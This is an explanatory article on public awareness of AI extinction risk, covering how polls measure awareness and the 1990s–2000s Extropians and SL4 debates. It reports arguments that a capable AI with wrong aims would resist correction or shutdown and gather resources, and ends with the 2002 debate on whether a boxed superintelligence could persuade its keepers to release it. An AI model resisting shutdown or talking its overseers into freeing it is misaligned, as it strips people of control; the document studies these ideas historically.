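# Public awareness of AI risk: early online discussion, the case for telling the public, and opinion to 2026

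## What awareness of AI risk means and how surveys measure it

AI existential risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, including outcomes in which people survive but can never again decide what happens to them. A small number of people have argued about it on the internet since the 1990s. Many who write about it now do so to make the public aware of it, in the hope that voters who know of the danger will press governments to act. But "aware" can mean different things, and polls that seem to measure the same thing can give very different figures, depending on what the pollster asks and who answers.

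### The argument and the dispute about its size

The argument starts from the claim that AI progress will not stop at the human level. *The Problem* presents this argument for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000 that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI uses that term for an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. *The Problem* cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of the board game Go and surpassed every human player within three days. It also notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. MIRI's researchers expect AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence.

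Engineers train an AI by adjusting a vast set of numbers until its behavior scores well, rather than by writing aims into it, and many different aims could produce the same good behavior in training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar that was once a fair guide to nutrition and now leads them to eat junk food. Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue the aims its makers or users intend, and MIRI considers it unsolved. Even without hating anyone, a capable system with a wrong aim would have reason to resist correction or shutdown, since either would keep it from reaching that aim, and to gather resources, which help with almost any aim. The result would be an extreme case of what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate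 outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. The last step in MIRI's argument is that this method no longer works once a failure can kill everyone, so alignment must work on the "first critical try". MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively.

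Few AI researchers go that high. In a 2023 survey, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). A minority gave very high numbers, which pulled the mean far above the median. In May and June 2026, a panel of experts for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules before deaths reached that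 scale, so they in effect reject the claim that humanity gets no second try.

Researchers have studied why people who know the technology disagree this much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading the arguments may persuade people, or worried people may be more likely to read them, and we can't tell which from a correlation. Experts also disagree partly because they define "doom" differently. Insiders call their estimates of the risk "p(doom)", but as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, some mean literal extinction while others include lesser disasters, and there is no scientific method for determining the odds of either.

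### Five things a poll might be measuring

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that scholars often use "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, although the words mean different things. "Awareness" of AI risk is similarly imprecise. In its weakest sense, it means only having heard of the danger. Someone who has seen a film about killer robots, or a headline quoting a worried scientist, can truthfully tell a pollster they have heard of the risk, even if they never thought about it again.

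In a stricter sense, awareness means connecting AI with human extinction without being prompted. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that has followed public awareness of the subject for over five years, measures this by asking American adults to list the three events they think are most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Respondents count as aware if they write "AI", "robots" or "computers", but not if they write "technology". Readers of the results objected that a person may know the argument about AI and still consider three other dangers more likely. The Observatory's author agreed but doubted that this matters much, because few people take even three other extinction risks seriously.

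That reply looks too quick, because a respondent who leaves AI off a short list may have run out of room. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) put nearly the same question to 1,452 British adults. The great majority filled all three slots, most often with climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

Concern means saying one is worried when a survey names the danger, which requires little of the respondent. Salience is how high people rank an issue among those that matter to them or decide their vote. A voter can be sincerely worried about extinction when a pollster mentions it and still choose a candidate because of a promise about rents.

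Experts show the same gap. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs all came higher. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology, and they present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. But the result does not contradict the previous year's median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction. A researcher who gives that estimate may well worry more about fraud, and the question allowed only one answer.

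Support for a policy, such as a government-ordered pause in AI development, is a fifth measure and needs its own question. The Existential Risk Observatory found that people it counted as aware often support a pause, but so do some it counted as unaware, who may have other reasons, such as concern about jobs. A poll showing majority support for regulation is therefore a poor measure of how many people have extinction in mind, and support may not rise when awareness does.

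### Why people agree with more than they mention

An open question lets people answer in their own words, while a closed question gives them a list of answers to choose from. The choice between the two can change a result by more than 20 points, as an experiment in Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* shows. After the 2008 American presidential election, pollsters asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. When the economy was on a list of five issues, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it when there was no list. Only 8% of the people given the list gave an answer that wasn't on it, while 43% of those without it named an issue the list had left out.

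Surveys about AI causing human extinction show a similar pattern. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI unprompted, whereas about 17% had picked it from a list by the polling company YouGov a year earlier. Climate change showed the opposite pattern, with 58% naming it unprompted and 38% choosing it from the list. One likely reason is that people gave three answers in the open survey but chose only about two from YouGov's list. That should have raised every unprompted figure, yet AI's was still lower. Rethink Priorities offers two explanations, both of which it calls speculative. People may not think of AI until somebody suggests it, and then find the idea plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and feel more comfortable choosing it when it appears on a pollster's list.

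Asking respondents only whether they agree or disagree with a statement raises the figures further, partly because some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. Pew finds this habit, called acquiescence bias, stronger among less educated and less informed respondents, and stronger again when an interviewer is present. Respondents can also agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority without choosing it over action on climate change or cheaper food. So many people may agree with an alarming statement in one poll while few mention the risk unprompted in another, and both polls can be right, because people can accept a claim that was not already on their minds.

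Wording also affects answers within each type of question. Framing is the choice of which aspect of an issue to put first, such as jobs, children or extinction, and survey questions can be framed in different ways. In January 2003, 68% of Americans told Pew that they favored military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but 43% did when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. The order of questions matters too. People who have just answered closed questions about a subject are much more likely to mention it in a later open question, so a pollster who wants to know whether people think of AI unprompted has to ask before mentioning it.

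Critics make a version of this complaint about the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues add that a single number hides how unsure researchers are. Katja Grace, who led the survey, maintains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey's methods are. The critics' own survey is also limited, since only about 5% of the researchers they invited completed it. Still, public polls give some support to the worry about numbers. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked ordinary respondents for probabilities,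 many gave a figure, sometimes a high one, even though they did not see AI as an extinction risk.

### Sampling error and online panels

Suppose a pollster asks 300 randomly chosen adults to list likely causes of extinction, and 20% of them mention AI. Another 300 adults would have given a slightly different share through luck alone. The standard error (SE) measures the typical size of that luck:

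SE = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share who gave the answer, written as a fraction, and n is the number of people who took part. In the example, SE = sqrt(0.2 × 0.8/300), which is about 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. The margin of error that pollsters usually report is roughly twice the standard error, here 4.5 points either way, so the true share is probably between 15.5% and 24.5%. Because the error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many people. A comparison between two polls has the sampling error of both. If a poll of another 300 people a year later found 26%, the margin of error on that six-point rise would be about 6.7 points, so chance could explain all of it.

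The formula assumes a random sample, and many polls on AI risk do not have one. A probability-based panel recruits its members by drawing home addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers most of the population. An opt-in panel takes people who come to it through advertisements, reward sites or their own sign-up. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) checked three American samples of each kind against 28 facts known from government records and high-quality federal surveys. The probability-based panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The opt-in errors were much larger on some questions, such as the share of adults who receive food stamps, which those samples overstated by 16 points. More respondents would not have fixed this, because the error came from who was in the sample.

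People who attend an event on AI risk are an extreme case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before one such event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers. The questions were worded slightly differently and asked more than two years apart, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to come.

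The American Association for Public Opinion Research considers it "misleading" to report a margin of sampling error for opt-in samples. The pollster Gary Langer repeated that warning at the association's conference in May 2026 and also warned about a newer problem, AI-written answers. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) cites two studies that found signs of such answers in 4.4% and 6% of cases on Prolific, the platform that both the Existential Risk Observatory and Rethink Priorities used. Fake answers at those rates would hardly affect a finding that 60% of people are concerned, but they could badly distort a measure of unprompted awareness that began in single digits.

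Opt-in polls can still be useful for tracking change. If a pollster asks the same kind of panel the same question each time, a steady bias largely cancels out in comparisons between waves. But the bias may not stay steady as AI-written answers spread.

### From opinion to politics

One idea about how opinion might affect what governments do is the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without others dismissing them as absurd. The Mackinac Center, the Michigan think tank where Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s, defines it as the range of policies a politician can support without jeopardizing re-election. The center's *What Is the Overton Window* uses drunk driving as its standard example: after decades of advocacy, all fifty states have tough penalties, and a politician who proposed weakening them would be very unpopular.

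Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. A hundred legislators may each worry about AI in private but keep quiet because each expects the others to laugh. Rethink Priorities' second guess is that some people leave AI off their lists to avoid looking silly. If that is right, campaigners also need to change what people believe about one another. Ordinary polls of awareness or concern do not measure those beliefs.

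The Existential Risk Observatory believes that higher awareness makes governments significantly more likely to reduce the risk. Its surveys can show that awareness is rising, but not why, or what effect the rise will have. They therefore cannot settle what is most in doubt about the effort since the 1990s, which is whether three decades of writing informed the public and whether an informed public changes what happens.

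## The Extropians mailing list and the first online arguments, 1991 to 2000

People wrote about machines that could outthink their makers and keep improving long before anyone argued about them online. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion", and he thought this would more likely than not happen before 2000. Muehlhauser (2012), a timeline of early writing on AI risk, also quotes Good's view that the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after.

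Vinge called the arrival of smarter-than-human minds the Singularity because he thought existing models of the future would break down at that point. Much of the early online argument about the term took place on the Extropians mailing list.

### The list and its members

The Extropians list began in 1991. Its members were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome aging, death and other limits of human biology. Many were also libertarians who trusted markets more than governments. The philosopher Max More had helped found the movement. Other members included the economist Robin Hanson, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg, and Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics. Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer who later received the first bitcoin payment, was also a member, as was Eric Drexler, who had popularized nanotechnology, the proposal to build machines and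 materials atom by atom. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined as a teenager and soon wrote at length about AI.

AI was one of many subjects on the list, along with cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), Mars, privacy and politics. The surviving archive of the original list starts in 1996 and holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. The list probably had hundreds of readers at any one time. Outsiders were also unlikely to find the discussion later. In 2012 a reader of *AI Risk and Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's timeline, pointed out that the site holding the archive blocked search engines, so its posts didn't appear in Google. The reader then put up a copy that Google could index.

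Members usually replied by quoting a message and answering it a few lines at a time. This made objections hard to dodge, because the quoted text appeared above the answer. But no editor cut the replies or kept anyone on the subject, so arguments could wander. In March 2000, Yudkowsky and a member who signed as den Otter went from debating whether an AI would want to preserve itself to debating whether altruism was a handicap for the vampire in the television series *Angel*.

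### A malicious machine, September 1996

Bostrom asked the list how likely it was that a malicious AI could bring disaster to a society determined to take precautions. He imagined a machine a million times faster than a human brain, which could change attitudes and policy through suggestions that all seemed reasonable, while appearing to be "a perfectly decent machine". He thought even one such machine could probably annihilate humanity within decades.

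Clemmensen (1996), in *Re: Thinking about the future*, answered on 3 September that weeks would be enough, because an AI could add computing capacity to itself, use the extra intelligence to find further improvements, and repeat. Clemmensen wrote that even an AI without malice was likely to destroy humanity "as a side effect" unless actively preserving humanity was one of its goals.

About two hours later, Forste (1996), in *Thinking about the future*, accepted that a superintelligence might be able to destroy civilization but doubted that it would want to. He argued that doing so would get in the way of almost any other project it cared about, because so many of those projects would benefit from cooperating with people. He compared this with human bloodlust, which usually loses out to the desire for sex, money and influence because violence is a poor way to get them in a modern society.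 He admitted he might be "an ostrich" and asked for counterarguments.

Clemmensen's message already contained one. Forste was answering the fear of an AI that wants people dead, but an AI with other uses for the planet could kill people without wanting them dead. His reply works only as long as people are worth more to the machine as partners than the resources they occupy, which becomes harder to assume as the machine becomes more capable.

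Other members had cruder fears. In December 1996 one wrote that much of humanity annoyed him even with his IQ of 160, so he could hardly imagine the patience an AI with an IQ of 1600 would need to keep from starting Armageddon. Yudkowsky (1996), in *SI: Unimaginative extrapolations*, mocked this as a failure of imagination. The criticism was fair, since an AI need not share the human trait of irritation, but at that time Yudkowsky wasn't much worried about other reasons an AI might harm people.

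### "Staring into the Singularity" and Bostrom's forecast

Yudkowsky was 17 when he announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the list on 18 November 1996. A reader commenting on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no version of the essay older than one revised in 2000, so the announcement is a better guide to what he first meant. In the announcement, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) says the essay tries to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and explains why discussing life after the Singularity is futile. The essay also offers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

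He had tried out part of the case in a dispute with Hanson that month. Hanson suggested that getting smarter might become so much harder with each step that smarter beings would take longer to improve themselves than duller ones. Yudkowsky, in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, replied with what he called recursive Moore's Law. Suppose computer power doubles every two years, and that computers take over the research once they match human researchers. Each doubling still takes two years of work, but computers that run twice as fast do that work in half the time:

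2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

On these assumptions computer power becomes infinite after four years. Leitl (1996), replying in the same thread, objected that the doubling had already stopped, because chips were nearing saturation and memory was hardly getting faster. He was wrong about saturation, as computers kept improving for many years. Hanson returned to the argument in 1998 with a better objection. He noted that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast computer hardware improved, so more thinking did not simply mean faster doubling. Yudkowsky then conceded that the scenario was not plausible as a literal forecast. He had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, and he complained that it left out the more important possibility that machines would think better as well as faster.

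The claim that people could not comprehend such minds rested on a definition of smartness. Yudkowsky's *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996) defined it as a measure of what someone finds obvious, can invent and can comprehend, so a smarter being has thoughts that a less smart one cannot comprehend. A member called Twirlip objected that nobody could confidently extend the curve of smartness upward, because it might level off at some universal point.

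Two years after the essay, Yudkowsky recalled that he had been sure the "Powers", his word for superintelligences, would be ethical, and that he would therefore survive and become one himself.

Bostrom argued in "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998) that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. To estimate the hardware it would need, he multiplied the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, which gives about 10^17 operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec's work on the retina gave a lower figure of 10^14. If Moore's Law held, the fastest computers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. They reached both on schedule. The software was harder to forecast, and for that Bostrom looked to neuroscience and to networks that learn.

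### The 1998 discussion of Vinge's Singularity

Hanson was tired of conversations about the Singularity that never stayed with one question long enough to settle it. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) tried to fix this by having everyone address Vinge's version of the idea, with Vinge there to answer. He invited 34 people to comment, including Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson, Drexler and Moravec. Thirteen people commented, but none of those five did. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) limited each comment to 1,500 words and opened the debate to the whole list. The debate ran for two weeks from 6 September. In *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, Hanson (1998) arranged for Vinge and the commentators to receive every message with "singularity" in its subject line.

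Much of the argument was about whether anyone could know what came afterward. Vinge had written that people would understand posthumans as little as goldfish understand people. Finney replied that insects manage well without understanding humans. A butterfly doesn't know what a human is, but it avoids large animals, and fleas and roaches have thrived beside people for thousands of years. Humans might likewise predict the few aspects of a superintelligence's behavior that mattered to them. This rebuts the claim that nothing is predictable, but it does little to show that humans would survive, because a butterfly that avoids people can still die when they plow its meadow.

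Hanson thought that humans, unlike goldfish, can reason abstractly, so someone could explain a stranger kind of mind to them in terms they could follow. Vinge softened his claim in response to this criticism. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, was mostly satisfied that Vinge no longer literally meant "unknowable", only "qualitatively less understandable". Bostrom thought it was harmful to include unpredictability in the definition of the Singularity, because if nobody can foresee anything about the world after it, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well.

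They disagreed just as much about speed. Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, in which superhuman minds transform the world in a burst, from a soft one that might take a century. On 15 September he ranked a very hard takeoff first among the possibilities and no Singularity at all second, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of their own software. Max More expected a "Surge". He thought a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies, and that these would hold it to something like their own pace. Sandberg doubted that any one group could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest, since the United States had built nuclear weapons first and still could not stop others from building them. Yudkowsky told the list that with a Manhattan Project behind him he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years, and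 that the Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later.

His formal comment went further than anyone else's on whether humans would survive. He did not know whether Singularities improved their makers or took them apart for spare atoms, and he warned readers that if he had to choose between humanity and the Singularity, he would side with the Singularity. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, doubted that the choice would arise. He suggested that very intelligent beings might not want to dominate people, just as the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that they might need different resources. Bostrom took a middle view. He wrote that intelligence alone would not make a superintelligence noble, and that one could exist whose only purpose was to turn the universe's matter into park benches. But he found it hard to see why anyone would build it, and he expected a superintelligence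 to have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake.

Hanson did not get the focused debate he wanted. When he asked members to stick to Vinge's concept, Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that he was asking about "Earth's" Singularity. Vinge then wrote that he had never meant to specify what the world would look like afterward, and Hanson gave up with "O.K. Uncle." He concluded that Vinge meant little more than that big changes would come with superhuman minds. A 2013 anthology of transhumanist writing printed the discussion under eight names, including Brin, Broderick, More, Bostrom and Hanson but not Yudkowsky.

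### Whether a smarter machine would be a better one

On 7 September 1998, as the Vinge debate opened, Yudkowsky told the list in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) that his 1996 essay had got large parts of the subject wrong. He was still sure the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that their ethics would stop them from killing everyone, since "simple efficiency" might require it. He recommended going ahead anyway, arguing that humanity would die out sooner or later and asking whether it was so horrible to die giving birth to something greater.

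Bostrom disagreed with the premise, writing in an exchange that December that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral" (quoted in Yudkowsky 1998). He argued that some very intelligent people are wicked, and that a mind may recognize what is good without having any motive to do it. He therefore wanted to build strong moral drives into the machine, including a high value on human survival, and to take as many precautions as time allowed.

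Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that any list of values would contain errors, which a self-improving AI might amplify. He asked Bostrom to define "human", and described a machine with too rigid a definition that kept people alive forever, screaming and forbidden to change. He wanted programmers to have the AI look for correct moral answers. But this assumes that such answers exist and that the AI would care about them, which is what Bostrom had questioned. Bostrom was right that intelligence does not guarantee good aims, and Yudkowsky was right that people do not know how to write good aims down. Together, these objections come close to what researchers now call the alignment problem.

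Den Otter was the most alarmed of the regular writers. He wanted to "upload" people, copying their minds into computers and enhancing them step by step, before anyone built an AI. In a 1999 message in the thread *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, a writer who was apparently den Otter argued that a rational person would delay the Singularity at almost any cost until he could take part in it himself. In a January 2000 message in *Re: >H Re: transhuman-digest V1 #562*, a writer who also seems to have been den Otter put the chance that superintelligence would kill humanity at "much greater than 50%". The writer added that he normally gave lower numbers in discussion because they were less controversial.

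Yudkowsky answered that delay was more dangerous. Den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quotes Yudkowsky's estimate that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving. Yudkowsky thought the main threat was a nanotechnology war, which he expected before 2015, while his realistic date for a self-improving AI was 2020. He therefore concluded in the same thread that people should create an AI Power as fast as possible, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile. The nanotechnology war never happened, and much of his case for hurrying depended on it.

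### Old arguments and missing ones

Several steps of the argument that MIRI makes today had therefore appeared on the list by 2000. Clemmensen had argued that indifference is enough to kill everyone. Den Otter (2000), in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, argued that a machine could be expected to resist shutdown because it has to survive to pursue any goal, and survival requires control over its surroundings. Yudkowsky replied that self-interest was a product of evolution, which an AI would lack. But den Otter's reasoning didn't depend on evolution, since a machine could protect itself as a means to some other goal.

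The list had no account of how training could go wrong. Yudkowsky imagined programmers designing a "seed AI" that would start below human level and rewrite itself, so he and Bostrom argued over what its makers should write into it. Developers can't make that choice with today's training methods. Bostrom came closest to the later technology when he predicted in 1998 that methods such as neural networks would succeed within a fairly short time once the hardware was good enough. But he treated a machine with the wrong values as the result of a blunder, while MIRI treats it as the normal result of training.

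Large companies were also missing from these plans. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed that open-source volunteers develop the core technology, supported by a nonprofit institute and paid for by rich donors in Silicon Valley. Yudkowsky hoped an industry would grow around the free software, but he rejected venture capital because investors would probably insist on keeping the design private. Den Otter's warning about "a relatively small financial/technological elite", many of whom did not grasp the potential of their own machines, was closer to what happened. The *Plan* treats governments mainly as a source of interference. Yudkowsky proposed to oppose regulation of AI, evade it if it passed, and move the project to Australia or China if necessary.

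### Whether to tell the public

The *Plan* also contains the fullest discussion from this period of what ordinary people should hear. Yudkowsky sorted people by how useful or dangerous they were to the project. He wanted the full message to reach programmers and internet millionaires first, then other technology enthusiasts, and he estimated that it took at least a thousand actual readers to produce one helpful recruit. He wrote that the easiest path included "no fad television programs about the Singularity". He thought the movement should start preparing the general public only when necessary, or when it had the resources to win a public fight. He also thought that perhaps the Singularity should arrive without ever becoming a question of public policy, if that was possible.

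Yudkowsky did not expect the quiet to last, because he thought the idea was so powerful that somebody else would spread it. He wanted a favorable version to reach the public first. In his view, a writer could leave the most frightening parts out of an introductory article and link to them on the Web, but must not lie, and a reader who followed the links should not feel deceived by the introduction. He wanted to avoid giving the public a reason to stop him, but the *Plan* states that superintelligence might take the world apart, so anyone who read that far would learn of the danger.

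Den Otter (1998), in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, saw a different advantage in public ignorance. He wrote that only a handful of people, most of them transhumanists, grasped what was coming, and that this gave them a "huge" edge in the race to become superintelligent. Yudkowsky replied that this was a bit elitist and that the Extropians had neither money nor power. By March 2000 den Otter was warning him that people were "getting worried" and that talk of AI wiping them out while it found the meaning of life would not calm them. But he still expected most people to "never know what hit them", and he did not propose to warn them.

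A few members did want a wider audience. The Australian writer Damien Broderick had published *The Spike*, a popular book about the Singularity, in 1997. In his comment for Hanson's discussion, he called for "hard thinking and public dialogue" while people could still influence events. Another commentator, Alexander Chislenko, wanted to show the public that a good transhuman future was feasible and desirable. Neither proposed frightening voters into pressing governments to stop, which is what campaigners now have in mind. The *Plan* treated that outcome as a danger to prepare for, and in July 2000 its author helped to found the Singularity Institute to build the AI himself.

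## From promoting superintelligence to warning about it, 2000 to 2005

Yudkowsky expected most people to react badly to the idea of superintelligence, so he devised a scale of five "shock levels" to sort them by how much technological change they could accept. People at level 0 are comfortable with the technology they already have, and people at level 1 can cope with virtual reality or living to a hundred. Level 2 includes medical immortality, and level 3 includes nanotechnology, uploading and human-level AI. Level 4 is the Singularity and the end of life as people know it. Yudkowsky thought it was safe to explain an idea one level above someone's own, but that an idea two levels above would frighten them, though they might believe him.

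The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promoted nanotechnology, recommended the scale to its readers in *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*. It called the scale a key tool of "memetic engineering", the deliberate design of ideas so that they spread, and said careful wording could move people up the levels. In practice, people used the levels to show off what fascinated them. Yudkowsky complained that almost everyone used the scale for their fascinations, when he had meant it to measure what no longer shocked them. By his measure, New Agers were at about level minus three because pyramids still impressed them.

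### A mailing list for people who were hard to shock

Yudkowsky named his mailing list SL4 after the top level. It was already running in March 2000, when members discussed a Washington Post article there. Yudkowsky (2002) announced the list's first online chat in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, where he called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list and said it preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". The chat room usually had a dozen or more people. An SL4 page described the room as "sometimes newbie-friendly", unlike the list itself.

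An earlier list was even more selective. In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) reported complaints that the Extropians had too little to say about what to do now, and set up a separate list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the Singularity. Membership was for people with "time, brains, influence, or money". Yudkowsky noted that the movement had too many brains relative to its money, and expected to relax the standard of dedication for "any random millionaire" interested in joining.

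These rules kept the conversation from starting over whenever someone new arrived, which had been a weakness of the Extropians list. They also made the list the wrong place for newcomers who wanted to learn the basic argument or who doubted it. In April 2001, one subscriber told the Extropians that members were discussing how the public would react to the Singularity and how the Singularity Institute should handle the press.

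### An institute to build superintelligence

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, who had discussed the idea with him at a Foresight gathering that May. The institute, now called MIRI, originally aimed to build superintelligence, though it now wants governments to halt its development. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky set a target date of 2010, and preferably 2005, so that AI would arrive before nanotechnology could destroy humanity. After the founding, he dropped the plan to rely on open-source volunteers, thinking that a small private team might be enough.

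The *Plan* also describes his "nightmare scenario" for such an institute, in which the AI is almost ready to run and the board, made up of donors who thought the Singularity sounded cool, loses its nerve and starts to interfere. He asked who should decide how to program the last AI and answered, "Well, me, of course", or more generally, whoever understood the machine best. He did not want a vote, even among Singularitarians, because he saw no way to keep out the government or "every television commentator" once the question became political. By that reasoning, a public that knew what the institute was doing would also have tried to interfere.

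In April 2001 the institute had one full-time worker, Yudkowsky, and no code. *Making HAL Your Pal*, a Wired News profile published that month (McCullagh, 2001), introduced him as a 21-year-old planning for computers "far smarter than us". Some Extropians were as critical of the project as outsiders were. In an exchange quoted by the programmer Adrian Tymes, Eugene Leitl sided with an anonymous critic who called it "worthless speculation" and asked to see running code.

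Yudkowsky liked the headline but complained in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (McCullagh and Yudkowsky, 2001) that the article covered his life, his motives and other people's opinions of him without explaining what the Singularity was or what he proposed. He expected hostile reactions and thought there was a good chance that the government would "mess up the Singularity".

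### Why a smarter mind was supposed to be a better one

Yudkowsky had seen no reason to delay building a superintelligence because he believed it would work out what was right and do it. In a 2008 blog post, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he attributes this belief to "Eliezer1997", his name for his younger self. He had reasoned that if some things really are right and others wrong, a mind far smarter than ours would discover which and act accordingly. If nothing is right or wrong, he thought, a world in which the AI kills everyone would be no worse than any other. He concluded that the AI should be built in either case.

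Bostrom had already pointed out in 1998 what the first half of the argument missed, which is that a mind may know what is good without wanting to do it. The second half leaves out the possibility that things matter because people care about them. In that case people would have plenty to lose, and a machine that understood their values perfectly might have no reason to share them. Yudkowsky later concluded that his error was to take "a mysterious view of morality". He had assumed that any sufficiently clever mind would discover what is right and act on it, without asking what would cause a particular machine to do so.

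Yudkowsky gave up the argument in stages. By his later account, he began working on giving an AI good aims around 2000, as a backup in case there was no objective morality for it to find. By June 2001 the backup had become his main subject. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length document, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean a machine that benefits people and does not harm them, however far it improves beyond the human level. He wrote that failure could have unlimited consequences and that the future of humanity was at stake.

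He thought restraints would not help because they would have to hold against a mind that kept getting smarter. He rejected fixed commands such as the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and wanted designers to build a machine that would choose to stay friendly even when it could rewrite itself. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. He thought making the AI friendly would take relatively little work, and that even a project racing for the Singularity would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI. He also kept some of his old faith, and still hoped for a machine that would do the right thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was.

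Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates the final break to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would have done. He had once persuaded another would-be AI builder to take the problem seriously, and the man lamented that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky considered that reaction a trap, because it would have let him feel important when he most needed to feel foolish. He now advises readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as written by a different person with the same name.

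The 2008 posts are Yudkowsky's own recollections of events six or more years earlier, and he wrote them partly to teach readers how to admit mistakes. But documents from the time fit his account fairly well. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) no longer relied on a machine to discover morality for itself. The machine would have to work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and its makers would have to build it to care about the answer.

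Yudkowsky had still not concluded that anyone should slow AI development. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he reasoned that better computers make it easier to build an AI but no easier to make it friendly. With vast computing power, "any good hacker" might create one, and with still more, it might happen by accident. He concluded that the safest time to build a friendly AI was soon after computers first made it possible. The weak point in this argument is its assumption that hardware would keep improving whatever governments did, while the extra time would do little to help people learn how to make an AI friendly.

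### Talking through a box

In 2002, members of SL4 argued about whether a possibly dangerous superintelligence could be contained. Its makers would keep it on a sealed computer and let it communicate only by text until they were sure it was safe. Yudkowsky thought that a superhuman mind would talk its keepers into releasing it, but some members could not imagine anything it could say that would persuade them to do so.

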